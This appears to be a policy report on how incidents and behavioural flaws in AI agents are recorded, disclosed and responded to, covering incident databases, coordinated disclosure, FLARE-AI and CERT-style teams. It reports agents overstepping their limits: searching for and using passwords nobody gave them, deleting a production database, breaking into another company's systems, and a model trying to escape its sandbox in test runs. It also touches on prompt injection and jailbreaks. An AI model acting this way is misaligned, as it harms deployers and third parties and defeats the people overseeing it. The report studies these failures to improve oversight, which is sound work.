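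Incidents at deployers are even harder to count, because the deployer itself may not notice them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers cannot easily observe incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also argue that New York's new AI safety law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Voluntary reporting in medicine has long had the same problem.

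Near-misses are even scarcer. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them. The AIID accepts near harm, but Atherton and McGregor say that whatever prevented the harm should be independent of the AI system. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. By this reasoning, the shop's near-miss could qualify if an employee stopped the agent just before it used the password, but probably not if the agent's own software blocked the login. The flaw is the same in both cases, and a record of the second would also show other deployers a safeguard that works.

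The rule about tests has a similar effect. A tracker from MIT researchers uses a language model to classify every AIID incident, and it places only 2% of them before deployment. Yet most of the well-documented agent break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. The AIID alone therefore gives a poor idea of where developers have been finding serious misbehaviour.

### Missing causes and fixes

Public accounts rarely include the reason an agent failed. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show how the safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues could not determine from any record how much tool access the agent had. A company therefore can't use this data to find out whether, for example, requiring approval for deletions prevents losses like Replit's.

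Better labels help only a little. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that editors have applied none of them to the whole database. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents labelled with one widely used harm scheme when the database held more than 750. MIT's tracker uses a language model to fill such gaps and suggest possible causes, but a model working from a news story cannot recover details the journalist never saw, such as a permission setting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of the views of 23 academic and industry experts, concludes that many agent security incidents will stay hard to understand or reproduce unless reports cover the agent's autonomy, delegated tasks, memory and contact with other agents.

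Incident databases are also weak at follow-up. The OECD's software adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event, and it writes the summary when it creates the entry. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in came out more than a month after the event, and Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents between July and September. An entry made in the first few days would not include the report or the new explanation. The OECD also warns that its software is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events, so a company that publishes a careful repair report could appear to have had a second incident.

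The AIID's editors can attach later reports and responses to an old entry, which is better. But the October guide makes notes on later developments optional, so if an entry doesn't mention a repair, a reader can't tell whether the company made no repair or the editors didn't record one.

### Uneven coverage by language and sector

The OECD monitor's language filter offers Arabic, English, French and German, so a reader can't select coverage in Chinese, Hindi or Spanish. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on AIID summaries for some events elsewhere. They did not code the country or the language of the source, so readers can't use their registry to measure the gap in coverage.

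Differences between sectors are just as hard to interpret. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) looked for incidents affecting workers and found 600 in the OECD monitor but 57 in the AIID. The gap is partly due to method. The OECD figure covers US entries from January 2023 to August 2024 that software had tagged as affecting workers, and about a third of them were future threats. Ledford picked the AIID cases by hand after a keyword search and excluded speculative harms. Even so, policymakers who consulted only one database would get a very different impression from those who consulted only the other. Ledford also warns that reliance on news can over-represent some sectors.

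News coverage also changes with fashion. MIT reports that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of AIID incidents. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper on the organisation's own monitor, sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage. This is a sensible way to study attention, but not to measure whether agents have become safer, because a deepfake scandal may lower the share of stories about agents even if agents are no safer.

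Incident databases probably over-represent agent failures at software companies, because a programmer notices a deleted database within minutes and knows how to write about it online. A clinic whose agent quietly changes a few appointments may never notice.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Statisticians sometimes estimate how many cases nobody recorded by comparing two incomplete lists. The method came from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

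Suppose, with invented numbers, that one database lists 120 agent incidents and another lists 90, and that 30 incidents appear in both. The second database has found 30 of the first one's 120, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all incidents, then its 90 entries must be a quarter of the total, which is therefore about 360. As a formula:

$$
\text{estimated total} = \frac{120 \times 90}{30} = 360
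$$

Together the lists contain 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different incidents. About 180 more would have happened but appear in neither database.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. That assumption fails badly when both lists draw on the same news. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and the press covered only 360 of them. Two databases that picked independently from that coverage could easily have 120 and 90 entries, with 30 in common. The estimate would again be 360, which would miss the 640 incidents that were never in the news. If both databases also favoured dramatic stories, the overlap would grow and the estimate would fall further, to 180 if they shared 60 entries.

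The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the two lists share few entries because one covers mainly coding agents and the other mainly customer service. It also happens when editors fail to recognise that two entries describe the same event.

The real collections violate the independence assumption more directly. The Replit deletion appears in both the AIID, as Incident 1152 among its *AI agent systems* entries, and the Agent Incident Registry, as AIR-2025-0061. But Kumar and colleagues used incident databases as one of their sources, so a match may mean only that one team read the other's work. MIT's tracker can't serve as a second list because it takes all its incidents from the AIID. The 115 duplicates that Kumar and colleagues merged came from 17 overlapping kinds of source, not two independent lists. Kumar and colleagues also say that duplicates cannot reveal how many events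 were never disclosed.

A more promising comparison would use *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, in which the security company Cyera counts 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved, about twice the registry's 92. Someone would first have to match the two lists case by case and remove the registry's cases involving physical machines. If both teams worked from public accounts, the resulting estimate would still be a minimum, because it would miss unpublished incidents. Including those would require a list made in some other way, for example from a random sample of deployers' logs.

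### Why a count is not a rate

Calculating how often agents fail requires the number of incidents and the number of times people used agents. The databases have incomplete incident counts and no usage counts. Enkrypt AI's public site, *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), states that the registry provides no deployment base rates.

Use of AI agents is growing fast enough to make raw incident counts misleading. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly passed four million users. Suppose recorded incidents doubled from 40 to 80 in a year while the number of tasks given to agents rose from one million to ten million. A chart of incidents would look alarming, but the recorded rate would have fallen from 40 per million tasks to eight. If journalists had also lost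 interest and reported a smaller share of cases, the true rate might still have risen.

Some decisions don't require knowing how often agents fail. The PocketOS and Replit entries are enough to justify keeping backups where an agent cannot delete them, because the precaution is inexpensive and the loss can be severe. Test designers can also use the registry to write tests for failures that have already happened. But an insurer setting a price, or a business choosing between two vendors, needs to know how many tasks each agent carried out and how many went wrong.

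Developers do have such figures for their own tests. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs. But Anthropic designed those tasks to be impossible to solve without escaping, and a shop's refund agent will seldom face such a task.

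## Can coordinated vulnerability disclosure handle flaws in behaviour?

Incident databases mostly record failures that are already public. Computer security also has a process for flaws that have not yet hurt anyone, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, then publishes it after a fix or a deadline. CVD developed around mistakes in code, which differ in several ways from flaws in an agent's behaviour.

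### One software flaw, from report to advisory

Suppose the furniture shop's website runs on software that thousands of other shops also use. A customer who works in security changes one digit in the web address of her invoice and sees a stranger's invoice, including their home address.

She sends the software's maker a private report with the version number, the steps she took and what she saw. The maker acknowledges it and tells her when to expect an answer. An engineer follows her steps on the same version and also gets a stranger's invoice, which confirms the flaw. The engineer finds the code that fetches an invoice without checking whose it is, adds the check, and repeats the steps to make sure they no longer work. The maker and the customer agree on a publication date. On that day the maker releases the update with an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions and the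 update shops should install.

The flaw will usually also get an entry in the CVE list. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a full entry now contains a standard name for the product, a type for the weakness and a score for its severity. A business can look up the product's name to learn whether the flaw affects its systems.

### Why there is a deadline

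A maker would often rather wait, because repairs cost money, its customers dislike bad news, and the people at risk are mostly the shops' customers. The finder can put pressure on the maker by being able to publish the flaw, but publishing at once would show attackers how to read strangers' invoices before any shop could install a fix. A deadline gives the maker time to prepare a fix and limits how long it can delay.

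CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, is a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between the people who find flaws and the makers of the software. It normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. A longer deadline gives makers time for harder repairs, but it leaves users exposed for longer if an attacker has found the flaw independently.

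Some evidence suggests that publicity speeds up repairs. *An empirical analysis of software vendors' patch release behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, and estimated that the chance of a vendor releasing a patch at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high once the flaw was public. The study was observational, and it measured the effect of publicity, not of a deadline. Still, it suggests that vendors care about publication, as they must for a threat to publish to work.

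Project Zero's own figures are consistent with this. Makers fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that it reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. But Project Zero had no comparison group of makers working without a deadline, so other changes in the industry could explain the improvement.

### What AI companies accept

Many AI companies have no way to receive a report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36%) had no policy and no security contact. About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays people for valid reports. Only 48 vendors mentioned flaws specific to AI.

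Those that did were most likely to accept flaws that resembled ordinary security problems. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, and prompt injection in 10 of 14. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, were in scope in only three of 11 mentions, and hallucinations in one of seven. None of the 17 types of flaw that Piao and colleagues named specifically covered an agent overstepping its limits with no attacker involved.

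OpenAI went further in March 2026, when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers any potentially harmful action by one of OpenAI's agent products, if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. This would probably cover OpenAI's own browser agent if it searched for passwords. It might not cover the furniture shop's agent, because the shop built that agent itself and OpenAI supplied only the model.

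Someone reporting a flaw to Anthropic first has to work out what kind of problem it is. Anthropic excludes model content and responses from its bug bounty and asks people to email a separate address about them. Its voluntary commitments page lists another address for safety issues. A report about an agent that searches for passwords could plausibly belong in any of these channels.

### Where an agent's flaw doesn't fit

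The engineer could confirm the invoice flaw in a minute because the steps worked every time. For prompt injection, OpenAI requires the bad behaviour to occur in at least half of attempts. A shop's agent that searches for passwords in one run out of a thousand would fall far below a threshold like that, but with 20,000 runs a month, it would search for them about 20 times a month.

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that a report about a model's outputs include how often the bad output appears. Suppose the finder sees the agent search for passwords in four of 2,000 runs, or 0.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be between about 0.05% and 0.5%, which makes it harder for the developer to tell whether a repair worked. If the true rate was 0.2%, another 2,000 runs without a password search would be strong evidence that it did, but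 if the true rate was 0.05%, the same result would occur about 37% of the time without any repair.

The developer is better placed than an outside finder to pay for a larger test, and it has better records. Cattell and colleagues note that most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users can't see which version they are using or reproduce a problem after the developer changes the model.

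**Ownership** of the flaw is also less clear. The invoice software has one maker, but the agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, whoever wrote the scaffolding, and the shop that left a password in a shared folder. Piao and colleagues want companies that build on someone else's model either to forward relevant reports or to disclose which model they use and where to report problems with it.

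A tendency found in one developer's model may also appear in other developers' models. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable. Coordinators already handle a similar problem in software, where many products share components. But a software maker can often check a parts list to see whether its product contains the faulty component, while an AI developer has to test its model for the flaw.

Flaws in a model's behaviour can also be hard to patch. OpenAI argued, in policy wording that Piao and colleagues quote, that model problems were poorly suited to bug bounties because they are not vulnerabilities that "can be fixed directly". Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its design and redefining its purpose as possible remedies, all of which take more work than adding a missing check. They also warn that a problem fixed in one version can return in the next.

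This argument is weaker for agents than for chatbots, because much of an agent is ordinary software. The coding tool Cursor had a flaw that let a prompt injection make its agent run any code the attacker chose. Cursor patched the flaw even though its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities, and the patch didn't have to make the underlying model immune to prompt injection. Similarly, the shop can remove the password from the folder without waiting for a better-behaved model.

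Publishing an advisory about a software flaw helps defenders because they can install the update. Publishing a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is more dangerous, since some of those companies may have no defence ready. The case for secrecy is weaker when an agent oversteps by itself, for example by searching for passwords when a shop's refund tool fails. Such a flaw can cause harm even if no attacker knows about it, and a shop that hears about it early can restrict what the agent can reach. Secrecy still has some value because somebody could break the refund tool on purpose to set off the search. The finder can therefore describe the behaviour and the precautions but withhold the exact trigger.

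Finally, CVD relies on an outside finder to set the deadline. In most of the testing incidents of 2026, the developer found the behaviour in its own records, so nobody else could set one. AI companies do accept disclosure norms when they are the outside finder. For example, Anthropic aims to follow the industry's norms when its AI tools find vulnerabilities in other people's software.

A bill in the US House of Representatives would create a voluntary federal programme through which developers can disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* puts the programme under NIST, in consultation with CISA. Because reporting would be voluntary, developers could still choose not to disclose vulnerabilities.

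### Deciding what counts as a flaw

In the invoice report, nobody had to debate whether strangers should be able to read each other's invoices. When the flaw is in an agent's behaviour, the finder and the developer may disagree about whether the behaviour is wrong. Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure in 2024 mainly to settle such disputes.

They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's intent and scope. The developer publishes both in a model card, a document that describes a model and its uses. The intent states what the model is for, with measurable targets where possible. The scope includes known problems that the developer can't or won't solve in the next year.

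A finder submits sample inputs along with outputs the model should not have produced. The developer checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour contradicts the model card. It can reject a report on statistical grounds, for example if the finder picked a few bad results out of thousands of good ones. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can see confidential developer data that the finder can't. If the report is accepted, the system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically to catch the flaw if it returns.

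The developer writes the card, which is an obvious weakness. A card warning that an agent "may take unexpected actions" could rule out nearly every report about overstepping. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a clause on common use, which brings a task into scope once enough people use a general-purpose model for it, even if the developer never listed it. The panel seems to be the most useful part of the proposal for agents, because so many of their limits are implicit and someone has to decide, for example, whether an agent should have known not to use a password it found.

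*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of these ideas at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. Participants received detailed model cards and submitted statistically supported reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. The trial showed that people can run the process at an event, but it is harder to know whether a company would accept a panel's ruling against a product it is selling.

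### Getting one report to everyone

In 2025 Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors addressed who should receive reports of AI flaws. Many companies offered only an email address. Under their plan, a finder would fill in a standard form covering the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags to help the recipient prioritise. Each developer would run a disclosure programme that accepts safety flaws as well as security ones, allows anonymous reports, and keeps in touch with reporters while fixing the flaw.

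The plan also includes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could help, including model developers, app makers and the sites that host models. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and consider requests for more time. This is close to what coordinators do for software, but someone would have to work out which products contain which model, and companies don't always make that public.

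FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), released as a demonstration in July 2026, is a working version of part of this plan. Its makers first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most asked little about the model beyond its name, although developers said they also needed to know the version and how the person had accessed it. People can use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one transferable flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of form-filling.

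FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. If someone stopped the shop's agent before it did harm, and the reporter saw no way for an attacker to use the flaw, the report would presumably count as a hazard.

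The reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. One optional field identifies the session so the developer can find the run in its logs. The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the file without leaving a copy on the site, or choose who receives it.

The reports have many more possible recipients than confirmed ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and the paper describes commitments from several organisations to connect their systems. At launch, though, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the demonstration delivered reports only to "a few organizations", which they did not name. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* identifies CERT/CC as one recipient. CERT/CC receives the reports through VINCE, its platform for coordinating software vulnerabilities.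 Its staff review each report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted, and can issue CVE numbers.

So a report about the shop's agent could reach an experienced coordinator, but the model's developer would not have to respond. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, that such schemes need credible and authoritative organisations behind them. There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped the team improve the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave measuring FLARE-AI's effects to future work.

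### Legal protection for outside researchers

Testing someone else's system can break the law even when the tester means well, so some companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish or sue people who act in good faith. GitHub, for example, promises not to take legal action or notify law enforcement over accidental or good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy.

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy may not protect someone who studies an AI model's behaviour. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others, says the policy's wording doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

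In January 2026, HackerOne launched a separate safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it authorises good-faith tests of unintended outputs and safety bypasses, promises not to take legal action, and agrees to support researchers if third parties make claims over authorised work. Companies have to opt in to the AI version, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, is on by default in new programmes.

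Developers have protected outside evaluators inconsistently. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. These findings are compatible because a clause that protects a search for stolen data may not protect someone who provokes a model into misbehaving.

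Anthropic generally presumes good faith if a researcher follows its rules, but it reserves the final decision. HackerOne advises against letting the company decide alone. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic also requires researchers to notify it before they disclose a vulnerability, though it says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

The biggest gap for research on agents is probably the lack of protection against legal action by third parties. If a researcher tests whether an agent hunts for passwords and the agent logs in to a stranger's system, the developer's promise not to sue does not bind the stranger. GitHub handles a similar problem by sharing details of a report only after the affected third party commits not to sue. OpenAI requires researchers who test the connections between its agents and outside tools to follow the third parties' terms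 of service. A researcher would be safer testing the agent on a fake shop with fake passwords, although the agent may behave differently if it recognises the shop as fake.

### Too many flaws, too vaguely described

A sceptic could object that models produce too many odd results to disclose one by one, and that many reports would merely describe behaviour the reporter disliked. Companies already make similar arguments. In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, eight vendors excluded some AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, and seven because the behaviour was expected.

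Cattell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to make mistakes. A report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy method for getting spam past the filter is valuable. People can therefore disclose the method, or more generally the class of flaw, without reporting every instance.

Some bounties already work this way. OpenAI (2026) pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on all its biosafety questions, and may pay less for partial success. For the shop's agent, a suitable class might be "when a permitted tool fails, the agent searches for passwords that nobody gave it". This description includes a trigger, an action and a limit, so any developer can build a test for it. Anthropic's term "persistence" also covers this behaviour and is useful for explaining incidents, but it is too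 broad to show a shop what to change.

Agreeing on classes of flaws could take years. CVE began in 1999, but the standard catalogue of software weaknesses followed only in the mid-2000s. AI has several competing lists of flaws and harms, and Longpre and colleagues found that the existing forms collect information that doesn't translate easily from one system to another. Some oversteps may have no recognisable trigger. A developer can count those and limit their damage, but can't give other companies much of a description to test against.

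### Running the routine for an agent

Suppose a technician at the shop notices that the agent searched a shared folder for passwords after the refund tool failed. The first two steps of CVD would work almost unchanged, but the later steps would have to change more.

| Step | What stays the same | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder tells the maker first | The report adds the agent's tools, its permissions and the number of runs |
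| Acknowledgement | The maker confirms receipt and gives a date for its answer | Nothing |
| Reproduction | The maker checks the claim | The maker estimates how often the behaviour occurs |
| Fix | The maker removes the cause if it can | Deployers get a precaution first, and the maker retests every new version |
| Agreed date | The maker cannot delay indefinitely | The precaution and the exact trigger get separate dates |
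| Advisory | It names the affected products | It tells deployers which permissions to change and how often the behaviour still occurs |

A deadline of 45 or 90 days is reasonable for publishing the trigger but much too long for suggesting a precaution. The shop can take a password out of a shared folder in an afternoon, so the developer has little reason to wait three months before suggesting it. If retraining takes longer than the deadline, the developer can publish how often the agent still misbehaves, and the shop can decide whether to keep using it for refunds.

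## What does a computer emergency response team do, and who does it for AI agents?

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) receive reports of computer security problems, help people respond and warn others so that they can take precautions. Many teams use the name CSIRT, for computer security incident response team, because Carnegie Mellon University owns "CERT" as a trademark.

### From one worm to a network of teams

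On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. The program broke into computers by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing passwords. Morris apparently meant it to spread unnoticed, but it kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected, and the copies used so much computing power that thousands of machines became unusable.

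Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and had fixes within about a day. Delivering the fixes was harder because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and so couldn't receive them by email. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the congested network delayed it until it was of little use.

Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). People could phone the center at any hour, and its staff knew whom to call next.

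One team could not serve everybody, so other kinds of team formed. A product team works for a software maker and handles flaws in that maker's products. A national team, such as CISA in the United States or JPCERT/CC in Japan, serves a country. In a sector sharing centre, companies in one industry, such as banking, warn each other about threats. When another worm spread in 1989, the early teams coordinated badly across time zones and languages, and the next year they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 member teams. A new team needs existing members to sponsor it, so a member who calls a stranger at a member team in another country has some reason to trust the answer.

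### How one warning travels

People who share a warning need to say who else may see it. Most teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who receive it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
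| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose intruders discover the invoice flaw before the software's maker fixes it, and use it to copy customers' addresses from a shop in Ohio. The shop reports this to the maker's product team and CISA, and labels its report TLP:AMBER+STRICT because it contains customer details. The German national team, whose staff found the right person at CISA through FIRST, sends CISA a similar report. Both reports list the same internet address as the source of the attack.

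With the shop's permission, CISA sends that address to the retailers' sharing centre as TLP:GREEN. Members search their own logs, and one finds the address and blocks it before losing any data. Once the maker has a fix, it publishes an advisory marked TLP:CLEAR. Each wider audience gets less detail about the first victim and more advice on what to do.

The labels have no legal force, but they work because people stop sharing information with anyone who ignores them. They would transfer fairly well to AI agents. For example, TLP:AMBER would let a developer warn the businesses using its model before the public hears. But a warning sent to hundreds of thousands of businesses will not stay private for long.

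### A shared name, and who pays for it

The German team and the shop in Ohio also need to know they are discussing the same flaw, so the CVE list gives each publicly known vulnerability one number. Advisories, scanning tools and repair schedules all use this number. Hundreds of companies and other organisations can assign numbers, but the non-profit MITRE runs the central programme with money from CISA.

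On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its government contract would run out the next day. Old entries would have stayed online, but new flaws might not have been given numbers. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Some board members announced a foundation to run the programme independently, and in May the European Union opened its own vulnerability database, which it had already planned.

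Depending on one sponsor was a risk, but adding rival lists is only a partial solution, because the numbers are useful only if everyone uses the same ones. The Replit deletion, for example, already has one number in the AI Incident Database and a different one in the Agent Incident Registry. A new coordinating body for agents would do better to fund one numbering scheme from several sources than to start another.

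CVE covers only some agent misbehavior. The Microsoft 365 Copilot email flaw has a CVE number, but an agent's tendency to search for passwords would probably not qualify for one unless somebody showed how an attacker could exploit it.

### Who does these jobs for agents now

The closest thing to a CERT for AI is the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also houses the original CERT. The institute decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, and announced AISIRT that November. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* lists its tasks as analysing and responding to AI-related threats and security incidents, and leading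 research on incidents and vulnerabilities. AISIRT has sponsors in the Defense and Homeland Security Departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*. Because the team focuses on security, an agent that oversteps without an attacker falls only marginally within its scope.

Flaws and break-ins have separate known contacts. Somebody who finds a flaw can use the FLARE-AI form, and Carnegie Mellon University says AISIRT's experts will join CERT/CC's in reviewing the reports that reach CERT/CC. An American business that discovers a break-in can use CISA's online form without signing in. CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather the information (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The form is voluntary for most organisations,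 and a rule that would make some reports compulsory was still awaiting White House review that November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

Contact in the other direction works less well. A developer that discovers its agent inside someone else's system has to find a person there who will believe the message, which Anthropic struggled to do in July. A national team could help because it has spent years collecting contacts.

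CISA changed its form in November 2026 to make it easier to match reports from different victims. According to Pogorelec, it includes questions about whether the incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider threat, with terms from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. These categories would suit a company that an agent had broken into, because the agent would have used recognisable hacking techniques. The furniture shop would have more trouble reporting its own agent. "Insider threat" is perhaps the closest category, but an analyst who searched it would mostly find reports about disloyal employees.

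Matching reports could have helped in July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. A coordinator with reports from both companies might have linked the reports soon after Hugging Face's announcement, about four days before the companies made the connection, but too late to prevent the break-in.

Developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit with a mechanism for sharing information about threats to advanced AI. The forum's slides, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this continuing exchange from an incident report, which is a formal notice to a government body. The distinction matters to victims because a developer can share a general lesson about agents searching for passwords without the dates and addresses that would let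 a victim recognise its own case.

**Warnings to those not yet hit** come mainly from the developers and from agencies such as CISA. OpenAI's public announcement in July worked as a warning, since it led Anthropic to search its own records. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has a list of paying customers and can email all of them, which is an advantage over many software makers. Developers can't do the same for people who downloaded an open-weight model or who use a model through another company's product. A sector sharing centre could fill some of this gap. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

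In a draft of its national response plan, CISA (2024) divided the response to a serious cyber incident into four lines of effort: asset response, threat response, intelligence support and affected-entity response. Roughly, CISA helps the victim protect its systems, the FBI pursues the attacker, and intelligence agencies supply background. A private company that is attacked largely handles its own recovery and customers, often by hiring a commercial response firm.

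When an incident involves an agent, there may be no attacker to pursue, and much of the useful evidence is in the developer's logs. According to Johnson, critics ask why the large developers rely on small, little-known groups such as METR and Redwood Research when established incident-response firms exist. METR's staff know how to read thousands of pages of a model's reasoning, while a response firm knows how to find every account an intruder touched and get a business running again. The critics have the stronger case when it comes to helping victims, who need the response firm's skills.

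CISA has more experience with exercises than any other organization discussed here, but its exercises so far have rehearsed attacks. In the 2024 Cyber Storm IX exercise, participants practised responding to an attack on cloud systems that mainly affected food and agriculture. The first finding in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) concerns shared responsibility for cloud security. Responsibility for AI agents is similarly split between developer and deployer.

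CISA also held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024, in which officials and companies talked through invented incidents. It used them to write a voluntary playbook, published in January 2025, on what to share about an AI incident and with whom. Raunak and Cihon quote the playbook's definition, which covers events that jeopardise the AI system, systems it enables or creates, or information stored on them, "without lawful authority". This definition doesn't cover a stranger's website that an agent breaks into. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) does tell developers to run drills for control incidents. A useful drill would begin with an angry phone call from someone outside the company and involve no attacker.

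### Extending the existing teams

One way to fill these gaps is to give the existing teams more AI specialists and a wider remit. The main reason is that a victim usually can't tell whether a human or an agent broke in, since both can leave the same log entries. If agents had their own reporting office, the victim would have to work out which it was before knowing whom to call.

Many incident responders also think that their methods will extend to AI. In abstracts collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Saul of Amazon Web Services concludes that AI incidents call for the same planning cycle applied to new assets. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that existing plans are not enough, but that AI doesn't need a brand-new model either, because each phase of incident response has one specific weakness to fix. For example, responders are used to containing an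 incident by isolating part of a network, but with an agent they have to limit what it is authorised to do.

The case against giving AI agent incidents to security teams is that these teams look for attackers, and many of the incidents have none. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those cases came before today's agents, and the share is probably lower now. In the Agent Incident Registry, 92 of the 202 events seen in the field, or 46%, had no adversary. Security teams would still receive many such cases, with forms and training designed for attacks. CISA also lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so widening its remit without more money might slow its responses to everyone.

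NIST has begun work on this. Its May 2026 workshop drew more than 400 participants, and in November it published the findings as Internal Report 8621. As future work, NIST lists updating SP 800-61 (its general incident guide), creating new resources for model developers, and improving how incident information is shared. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed a separate workstream for misuse and malfunction, but they defined its scope as harm "particularly to national security and public safety", which would probably leave out a furniture shop's mistaken refunds.

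### Building a separate body for AI

A new body could take cases that no security team would recognise, such as an agent that sends thousands of customers a wrong price. It could hire people who understand training as well as networks, and hold confidential reports from several developers. It might then notice that three models have the same tendency, a pattern no single developer could see. According to the NIST abstracts, Violet Turri of the Software Engineering Institute recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports, partly because current records rely on second-hand accounts.

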